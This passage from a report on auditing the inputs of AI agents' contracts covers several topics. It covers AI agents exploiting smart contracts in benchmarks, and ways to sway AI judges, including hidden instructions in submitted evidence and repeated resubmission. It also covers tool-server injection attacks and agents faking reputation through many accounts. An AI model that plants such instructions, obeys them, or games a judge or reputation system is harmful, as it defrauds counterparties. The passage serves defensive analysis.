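- its internal accounting is wrong, as when a donation to a fund inflates the value of every share;
- something changes a pool's reserves outside ordinary trading;
- the program trades without a minimum price, or reads a figure before updating it.

The first group is closest to the problem of manipulable inputs, and most of the rest are coding errors that a careful reader of *f* could find. Wu and colleagues attribute the missed attacks to tools that search for fixed patterns without working out what a value represents. Many false alarms occurred because the tools didn't check whether an attacker could control the suspicious value.

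Their definition of a vulnerability compares two versions of events. Let τ be what happens when an adversary interferes, and τ\* the same operation under the same outside conditions without the interference. The program is vulnerable if the operation goes through in τ, the values behind it break a condition they should satisfy, and

Δ(τ, τ\*) > ε,

where Δ is the difference in the economic outcome and ε is a threshold for what counts as material. Take the borrower from the first section, who gets $60,000 against collateral that supports $15,000. Here Δ is $45,000.

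This definition gives the analyst a standard for what should have happened, which MEV non-interference lacks. But it still requires an operation to go through, so both definitions can miss a borrower that props up the price of its collateral to prevent a forced sale.

### AI agents that search for flaws

Unlike taint analysis, which follows rules written in advance, an AI agent can read a contract, guess what is wrong, write an exploit and try again if it fails. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in fellowship programmes run by MATS and the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the agent gets the source code, a private copy of the blockchain and an hour to exploit it. It succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 units more of the blockchain's currency than it started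 with.

Xiao and colleagues gave each of ten models eight tries per contract. Together, the models exploited 207 of the 405 contracts (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds. The models' training data probably described some of these attacks, so the results are more reliable for contracts that attackers exploited after the training data ended. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) together exploited 19 of those 34 contracts, or 56%. Opus 4.5, which had the latest cut-off date, exploited 13 of 20. A year earlier, agents had exploited 2%.

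The $4.6 million that the three models took from the later contracts is less informative, because two contracts account for 92% of the money.

As a further check against memorised answers, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new vulnerabilities, worth $3,694 in all. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. Both flaws were coding errors. One was a calculator function that credited tokens to whoever called it, and the other let anyone name themselves as the recipient of certain fees. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably find more.

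SCONE-bench does not report what share of its flaws involved prices or other inputs. Its contracts come from DeFiHackLabs, a public archive of attacks that Wu and colleagues also searched. They classed 177 of its 754 incidents (about 23%) as manipulation of a value the program relied on. The share in SCONE-bench may be similar, though the benchmark covers only part of the archive and leaves out attacks such as key theft.

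Human auditors report such flaws less often. Wu and colleagues counted 91 (7%) among 1,283 serious findings from Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete to find flaws before a contract launches. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of findings and the other a share of thefts. Still, one would expect this gap if auditors mostly read code and the weakness often lies in a market that the code only refers to.

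EVMbench takes its problems from the same platform. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), it contains 120 flaws from 40 code repositories, and an agent must find them, repair them, or exploit them on a private blockchain. Its creators tested 14 configurations of eight models and concluded that finding the flaw was the main difficulty. That is discouraging for a counterparty, who has to find a flaw before doing anything about it. The agent also has no internet access, so it cannot look up how much money is in a live pool.

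Nobody else trades on a private copy of a blockchain, so an agent that held a price at a false level for 20 minutes would meet no arbitrageurs and would avoid the losses that make averaged prices expensive to manipulate. SCONE-bench also starts each agent with a million units of the blockchain's currency, more than almost any real attacker has. Both features make some price manipulations look easier than they are.

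The scoring rule has the opposite effect on broken promises, because an agent has to finish richer and would earn nothing for working out how to stop a payment it owed. A test that made the agent the borrower, or the seller of an option, and scored it on what it avoided paying would be closer to what a counterparty needs to know. Such an agent could also have some say in the oracle before the contract starts.

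### Language models as judges

An AI judge is a language model whose verdict a contract uses as an input. Several of these tests also use language models as judges. In EVMbench, a model compares each agent's report with the list of known flaws and decides how many the agent found. Xiao and colleagues had three models decide which past attacks belonged in their benchmark, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed.

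The scores from these tests describe the agents and detectors, not how well a judge resists somebody who wants a particular verdict. EVMbench's judge also has an answer key, whereas a judge deciding whether a contractor finished a job has only the evidence it is given, much of which the contractor may have written.

A contractor could try to sway an AI judge by describing poor work persuasively, hiding an instruction to the judge in the document it submits, or resubmitting with different wording each time. An experiment could give the judge the same work many times, with honest and slanted descriptions, and count how often the verdict changed. That rate estimates *p*, the chance that a falsification succeeds, which the counterparty needs to tell how much a bond deters.

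Repeated tries can change *p* greatly. Suppose a judge wrongly approves bad work 10% of the time and gives each new description an independent verdict. If the program pays on the first approval and allows eight submissions, the chance that at least one is approved is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Ignoring the cost of writing the descriptions, a bond of 100 would then deter only gains up to 43, compared with 90 for a single submission.

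A panel of judges helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three judges has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a submission and all three must agree, the chance of a wrong approval falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one in eight submissions is about 0.8%. But models trained on similar text may be misled by the same description, and the panel's error rate could then be close to a single judge's. Testing the panel on honest submissions would not reveal this, because the errors that matter are the ones a contractor would look for.

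## Auditing the inputs of an AI agent's commitment

A counterparty that has scanned a contract for known flaws still has to find out who can change the contract's inputs. This takes more work when the parties are AI agents, because their contracts use many inputs besides prices. A contract that pays for a delivery might depend on a carrier's tracking page, a clock and a language model's judgment of a photograph.

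### What the contracts read

| Input | Example | Who can influence it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price feed | The value of collateral | Traders, the owners of a thin pool, the reporters |
| Tool output or web page | Stock in a warehouse | The tool's publisher, the server's host, anyone who can post to the page |
| Signed service response | A booking confirmation | The service, and anyone who supplies its data |
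| AI verdict | Whether a report meets its brief | Whoever writes the evidence or chooses the model and prompt |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine is running | The chip's maker and the machine's host |
| Clock | Whether work arrived by midnight | Whoever runs the clock or can delay a message |
| Identity or reputation | A seller's record with other buyers | The issuer of the identities, and anyone who can open many accounts |

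An agent gets much of its data by calling tools, which are programs that look something up or act on request. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes how an attacker could take over a tool server that many agents rely on. The attacker can keep returning correct data and add instructions to it, which some agents will follow. The report cites a count of 506 attempts to plant such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook also let people edit existing posts without logging in, so a page could change after an auditor had checked it.

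*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents get outside data through vetted gateways instead of directly from the web. A gateway keeps unapproved pages away from the agent, but it still passes on a false figure from an approved source.

Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about which software a machine is running. Proof-Carrying Contracts use it to assure both parties that the Airlock, the program that checks the agent's proofs, is the version they agreed on. Anyone may host the machine. The host cannot swap the software unnoticed, but it can pause the machine or switch it off. Allen and colleagues distinguish staying available from computing correctly, and describe availability as a particular strength of blockchains. A company that hosts its own agent's Airlock has a reason to switch the machine off when it is about to owe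 a refund.

A pause also interferes with time limits. The Airlock limits a proof's age in control steps, the checks it makes between the agent's calls, rather than in seconds. The borrower's agent could prove a 15-minute call safe because ether would fall by at most $10 a minute. If the host freezes the machine for an hour in the middle of the call, ether could fall by $600 before the call ends, which the proof does not cover. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require either a limit on pauses or a protection that works during one, such as a lease that expires unless the Airlock renews it.

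Identities matter because agents that have never met may rely on reputation scores. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that registers several accounts and has them report good experiences with one another. A program that counts endorsements cannot detect that they all came from one party unless somebody has linked each account to a verified owner.

### Proving where data came from

A secure website protects its reply to a visitor with a key that the two share. The visitor can be confident that the page is genuine but cannot prove this to anyone else, because the visitor could have used the same key to forge the page. Two research systems, Town Crier (2016) and DECO (2020), solve this problem.

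Town Crier fetches the page inside a protected part of a processor, which signs what it received, so the user has to trust the chip. DECO needs no special chip. It splits the visitor's key between the visitor and a verifier, and the verifier releases its half only after the visitor has committed to the page it received, so the visitor cannot forge a reply. The visitor can also prove one fact about a page, such as that a bank balance is above $10,000, without revealing the rest.

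Both systems can prove which site sent a page but, like any oracle, cannot prove that its information was correct or that nobody had influenced it. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an authentic hotel confirmation that the hotel will not honour. Similarly, Reid and colleagues note that a company's signature on the log of its agent's actions does not prove that the actions happened, but does commit the company to the log's accuracy. That commitment has some value because a victim can later point to a false signed statement, which the victims in the Eisenberg and Peraire-Bueno cases could not do.

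The party that fetches the page can also choose when to fetch it. If a score moves between 89 and 91 during the day, a supplier can collect a proof every minute and submit a favorable one, which would still be genuine. The contract therefore has to set the time of the reading or let the other side submit its own.

### Bonded recourse

The most detailed recent proposal for making agents' operators pay for damage is Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. Their system, Recourse, covers harm that an agent does while taking a permitted action, such as deleting too many rows from a customer's database. It works as follows:

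1. The operator, the company that runs the agent, registers a contract that states what the agent may touch, how to repair damage, what evidence counts and how to calculate compensation. It also locks up a bond.
2. When the agent acts, the software that connects it to the database signs a receipt for what changed.
3. If the action caused damage, a repair program restores what it can and signs a second receipt for what is still missing.
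4. The contract calculates compensation for the remaining loss from the two receipts, and pays after a waiting period unless somebody challenges the claim.

The sample contract for database updates pays at most $1,000 and requires a bond of $10,000. Recourse does not cover harm that nobody can measure or cap in advance, such as a leak of private data.

Each receipt is an input, and Bindschaedler and colleagues grade receipts by who vouches for them.

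| Level | Who vouches for the receipt | How the claim proceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Anyone can check it against public records | Pays unless challenged |
| L1 | The service provider signs it | Pays unless challenged |
| L2 | The operator's own software signs it | Goes to arbitration |
| L3 | The claimant describes what happened | Follows the contract's default rule |

The operator produces the L2 receipt and would have to pay for any damage it records, so it is sensible to send claims based on L2 receipts to arbitration. With an L1 receipt, the customer trusts the provider instead of the operator, which helps only if they are different companies. Where a provider does not sign its responses, Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using DECO or Town Crier to obtain L1 evidence.

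Automatic payment also assumes that someone will challenge a false claim. A claimant posts a bond *b*, a challenger posts γ*b*, and checking the claim costs *k*. The challenger wins *b* if it is right and loses γ*b* if it is wrong, so challenging is worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds

(γ + *k*/*b*) / (1 + γ).

If both bonds are $1,000 and checking costs $100, a challenger must be more than 55% sure of winning to expect a profit. With $100 bonds and the same checking cost, even a challenger certain to win makes nothing. Small false claims will therefore tend to go unchallenged.

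In simulations, Recourse roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with a system that only checked permissions and repaired damage locally. An ordinary escrow service with the same payment formula did exactly as well, so the blockchain's contribution is that no single company can withhold the money. When claimants inflated their losses and nobody challenged them, losses were about five times higher than in the cooperative case. When challengers colluded, the system wrongly rejected 58% of claims.

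These simulations use invented units and faults. In the trials on local copies of real services, every receipt was only L2, so under the paper's rules those claims would have gone to arbitration. The public test deployment used a stand-in for the arbitrator. The automatic route therefore still lacks a trial with evidence from an independent provider.

Better receipts would still not show whether someone had influenced the source. A signed page from a rating website would count as L1, so a contract could pay out automatically based on it. Even if half the ratings were fake, a challenger would find nothing wrong with the signature.

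### AI verdicts and shared rules

In the travel example from Proof-Carrying Contracts, the Airlock also holds €300 in escrow until the agency has booked three nights and the family has its visa. The money then goes to the agency, so the AI judge's hotel ratings help determine whether the agency gets paid.

A hotel can shape much of what the judge sees. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the judge beforehand on borderline and deliberately misleading examples, specifying what evidence it receives and limiting repeated attempts, though they acknowledge that these measures still need evaluation. The Airlock's recorded ratings stop the agency from asking again about the same evidence, but a hotel could still post better photographs. The contract therefore has to specify when new evidence justifies a new verdict, so that the agency can't keep trying until the judge approves.

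Reid and colleagues catalogue controls for agents that work across organisations, and sort them by how much governance the organisations share. Where the organisations have agreed on rules, they recommend common definitions, because two companies may mean different things by "deadline" or "authorised". They also recommend signed logs, waiting periods before a deal becomes final, a named arbitrator and joint tests of the agents.

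These controls depend on somebody setting up the shared rules and running the systems that support them. For agents that meet strangers on the open internet, Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile and limiting how much is at stake. The report lists controls without testing them, so it gives no measure of how much each would help.

Neither proofs nor shared rules remove every assumption. Ciliberto and colleagues ask the parties to attach at least one of four labels to each assumption that the contract relies on:

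- proof, if a mathematical argument establishes it;
- assigned responsibility, if a named party undertakes to keep it true;
- mitigation, if tests, monitoring or independent checks make failure less likely or less harmful;
- accepted risk, if the parties know that it may fail and go ahead anyway.

The labels make an assumption harder to overlook, but they do not make it true. Ciliberto and colleagues stress that a party's promise to take responsibility for a failure does not replace evidence that the failure is unlikely. Two careless agents could also mark every assumption "accepted risk" and sign the contract.

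### An audit in eight steps

An audit of inputs can follow the order below. It combines the points above with the earlier arithmetic on manipulation and is not a published standard.

1. List every input, including clocks, identity checks and verdicts.
2. Trace each input past the oracle to the people or instruments that produce it.
3. Name everyone who can move it, including the committing party's owner and allies, and the counterparty itself.
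4. Estimate the lowest manipulation cost for any of them.
5. Compare that cost with the gain across all contracts that read the input.
6. Check the timing, and what the program does when a reading is missing, late or in the wrong form.
7. Agree on the remedy before signing.
8. Keep monitoring the input for as long as the promise lasts.

Suppose a supplier's agent sells a year of machine parts to a buyer's agent and promises to refund $100,000 if the supplier's score on a public rating website is below 90 at noon on 31 December. A program holds the money and reads the score, which is the average of 400 customer ratings from 0 to 100. In December the score is 88.

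The program reads the score and the time. The score arrives over an authenticated connection, so nobody is likely to forge it in transit. But it comes from ratings, and anyone with an email address can leave one on this website, including the buyer, the supplier, and the supplier's owner and employees.

The 400 ratings add up to 35,200, an average of 88, and the supplier owes a refund only if the average is below 90. Fake ratings cost $50 each. If the supplier buys 80 ratings of 100 for $4,000, the total rises to 43,200 and the average of the 480 ratings is exactly 90. The supplier then keeps the $100,000 it would have had to refund.

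In general, raising an average of *m* over *n* ratings to a threshold *T* takes *n*(*T* − *m*)/(100 − *T*) ratings of 100. Raising a score of 40 would take 2,000 ratings and cost $100,000, the same as the refund. Unless the website catches it, the supplier would therefore rather buy ratings than pay the refund at any score above 40. If it has made the same promise to a second buyer, it would owe $200,000 in refunds, so it would save money by raising even a score of 0, which would cost $180,000.

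The buyer can cheat for even less. If the true score were 92, the buyer could spend $450 on nine ratings of 0, bring the score down to 89.98 and collect $100,000. The supplier would need nine ratings of 100 to cancel each rating of 0, so it would have to spend $450 for every $50 the buyer spends.

Both sides would wait until just before noon, because the program reads the score only once. Averaging the score over the last three months would help much less than averaging a market price does, because no arbitrageur removes a fake rating. The supplier could buy its 80 ratings on 1 October and still pay only $4,000. The longer window would mainly give the website more time to find and delete them.

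The rule for missing data can also be exploited. If the program pays no refund when the website is down, the supplier gains from an outage at noon. If it pays the refund, the buyer gains. If it uses the last available score, whichever party that score favors gains. A safer rule keeps the money locked, tries again for several days and then turns to a second source named in the contract. The program should also reject readings in the wrong form. Otherwise, if the website switched to a five-star scale, the program would read a score of 4.6 as far below 90.

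A missing message can mislead an agent as much as a wrong number. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an empty mailbox shows that nobody has written only if the mail service keeps messages until the program has dealt with them. A payment request that gets no reply may still have gone through, so they record it as a possible charge.

An input that was correct when an agent read it can be out of date by the time the agent acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that takes days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An auditor should check when the program reads each input and whether it rereads that input before acting.

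For the remedy, the contract could hold the $100,000 for 30 days after the reading and let either side dispute the score. It could name an arbitrator with access to the website's records and include the supplier's written promise not to buy ratings, directly or through others. The arbitrator's decision would be another input, and the parties would have to check who could influence it. Ciliberto and colleagues likewise argue that an automatic remedy needs the same analysis as any other part of the contract.

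Monitoring would mean watching how fast ratings arrive. If the website normally receives four a week for this supplier, 80 in one week would stand out. A supplier that began buying one or two a week in January would probably escape notice.

### Redesigning the rating

The index fails at the fourth and fifth steps, so the parties need either an input that costs more to manipulate or a contract that gives less reason to manipulate it. Accepting ratings only from people who have bought something helps less than it seems, because the supplier could place orders with itself and get its money back, less the website's fee.

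The parties could replace the website with a survey. At signing, they give a survey company a list of the supplier's 400 existing customers, excluding the buyer and any firm connected to either side. In December the company secretly draws 40 names and asks each customer whether the supplier delivered what it promised. The program refunds $2,500 for every "no", up to $100,000.

This changes the supplier's gain as well as its cost. One answer is worth $2,500 to the supplier, and each customer has a one-in-ten chance of being among the 40, so persuading one customer to lie is worth at most $250 on average. Under the original contract, each of the 80 fake ratings was worth $1,250 and cost $50. If paying a business customer to lie costs more than $250, including the risk that the customer reports the offer, the supplier has no reason to try.

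The buyer gives up some protection in return. If 12% of customers are unhappy, about five of the 40 will say no, and the refund will be around $12,000. The original contract appeared to promise much more, but a supplier willing to cheat would never have paid it. Raising the refund to $10,000 for each "no", up to ten, would bring the average refund to about $48,000, but lying would become profitable at up to $1,000 per customer.

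### Can the buyer cheat instead?

The buyer wants customers to say no. If 88% would otherwise say yes, a false no from a randomly chosen customer is worth $220 to the buyer on average, close to the $250 that the supplier would gain from an unhappy customer's false yes. The buyer cannot add friends to the list after signing, but it might have added some before then, so the supplier should check the list too.

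The survey company is a bigger risk, mainly because the buyer might get it to report a false count. If the honest refund is $12,000, the buyer could gain as much as $88,000 from a false report that all 40 customers said no, while the supplier could save at most $12,000 from a false count.

To guard against this, the company can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the randomly drawn names before making any calls, which fixes the draw without revealing the names. Before the program pays, the company shows the names and answers to an auditor, who calls some of the customers back. A few calls would expose 40 invented refusals. Two invented refusals, worth $5,000, might go undetected unless the auditor called everyone, which would cost nearly as much as the survey.

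The four labels then apply as follows.

| Assumption | Label | Who answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The program pays $2,500 for each "no" in the final count | Proof | Nobody needs to |
| The company draws names at random and keeps them secret | Assigned responsibility | The survey company |
| Too few customers lie to matter | Mitigation | Both parties, through the secret draw and the call-backs |
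| The supplier treats this buyer as well as its other customers | Accepted risk | The buyer |

The last assumption remains because the survey measures other people's experience. The supplier could neglect the buyer while looking after the 400 customers on the list, and every answer would still be honest. In the terms used earlier, fidelity would hold but adequacy would fail.

### What an audit costs

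An agent that signs hundreds of small contracts a day cannot investigate each one like this. Software can do some of the work, but cheap scans like the one by Xiao and colleagues check for flaws in code, not for people who sell ratings.

The parties can also share the work. Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, each with the assumptions behind a service such as payments or bookings. If the provider changes its rules, a user can trace which contracts depend on the old ones. This saves a lot of effort in the second and third steps of the audit. It helps less with the fifth, because the gain from manipulation depends on who signed which contracts. More contracts also depend on a widely shared input, which makes it more rewarding to manipulate.

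Some promises are too small to justify the expense. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling one undisputed claim on Ethereum would cost $167 at the prices they assume, about a sixth of the $1,000 maximum payment in their database contract. For promises this small, a counterparty may do better to ignore the bond, split the work into small stages and stop dealing with anyone who disappoints it.

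### Hidden allies

An audit can identify the supplier's owner and subsidiaries, but not a friend with no recorded connection to the supplier. The problem may be worse among AI agents. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to only about 17,000 people, roughly 88 agents each.

The auditor could ignore who the allies are and assume that the supplier can use anyone's help. This works for the fake ratings, because they cost $50 whoever posts them. It fails when the cost depends on who makes the change. An outsider might have to break into the rating website to change a score, while the website's owner could do it for nothing. An auditor who assumes that every owner is an ally will therefore reject every input.

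Reid and colleagues suggest linking every agent to a verified person and giving each person at most one basic credential. That would expose a person who runs 88 accounts, but not a company that asks 88 employees to help. The parties could also declare their allies in writing, with a penalty for leaving one out, so that if an undeclared ally is discovered, the counterparty can at least rely on the false statement. The declaration doesn't help if the ally is never discovered, so the parties still need enough margin between the cost of manipulation and the gain from it to allow for mistakes about who is connected to whom.

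### Inputs that become unsafe after signing

An input that passes every step can still fail a year later. Suppose the rating website deletes old ratings and leaves 40, with the average still at 88. Eight fake ratings would then be enough to restore the score, at a cost of $400 instead of $4,000. The gain from manipulation can change too, because other people can write contracts on the same index without telling anyone.

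The parties can set conditions on the input. For example, the contract might require at least 300 ratings and switch to the survey if the number drops below that. The parties can also cap the total at stake and repeat the fourth and fifth steps every month. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic limits and pauses of this kind for agents that deal with strangers.

But each safeguard adds something new to manipulate. A supplier that would gain from the switch to the survey can ask friendly customers to delete their ratings until fewer than 300 remain. A right to cancel when the input looks unsafe is worse, because a party that can make the input look unsafe can cancel whenever it likes. The parties can reduce this danger by making the backup pay about the same on average as the original, and by letting a warning delay payment without cancelling the debt.

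Monthly checks also miss whatever happens between them, and private contracts on the same index may never be discovered. A counterparty can tolerate these gaps in a promise that lasts three months. Over ten years, the rating website may close or be sold, perhaps to the supplier, and the parties cannot write a rule for every case. They would have to let someone decide later which input replaces the old one, and that person's decision would become the input most worth influencing.
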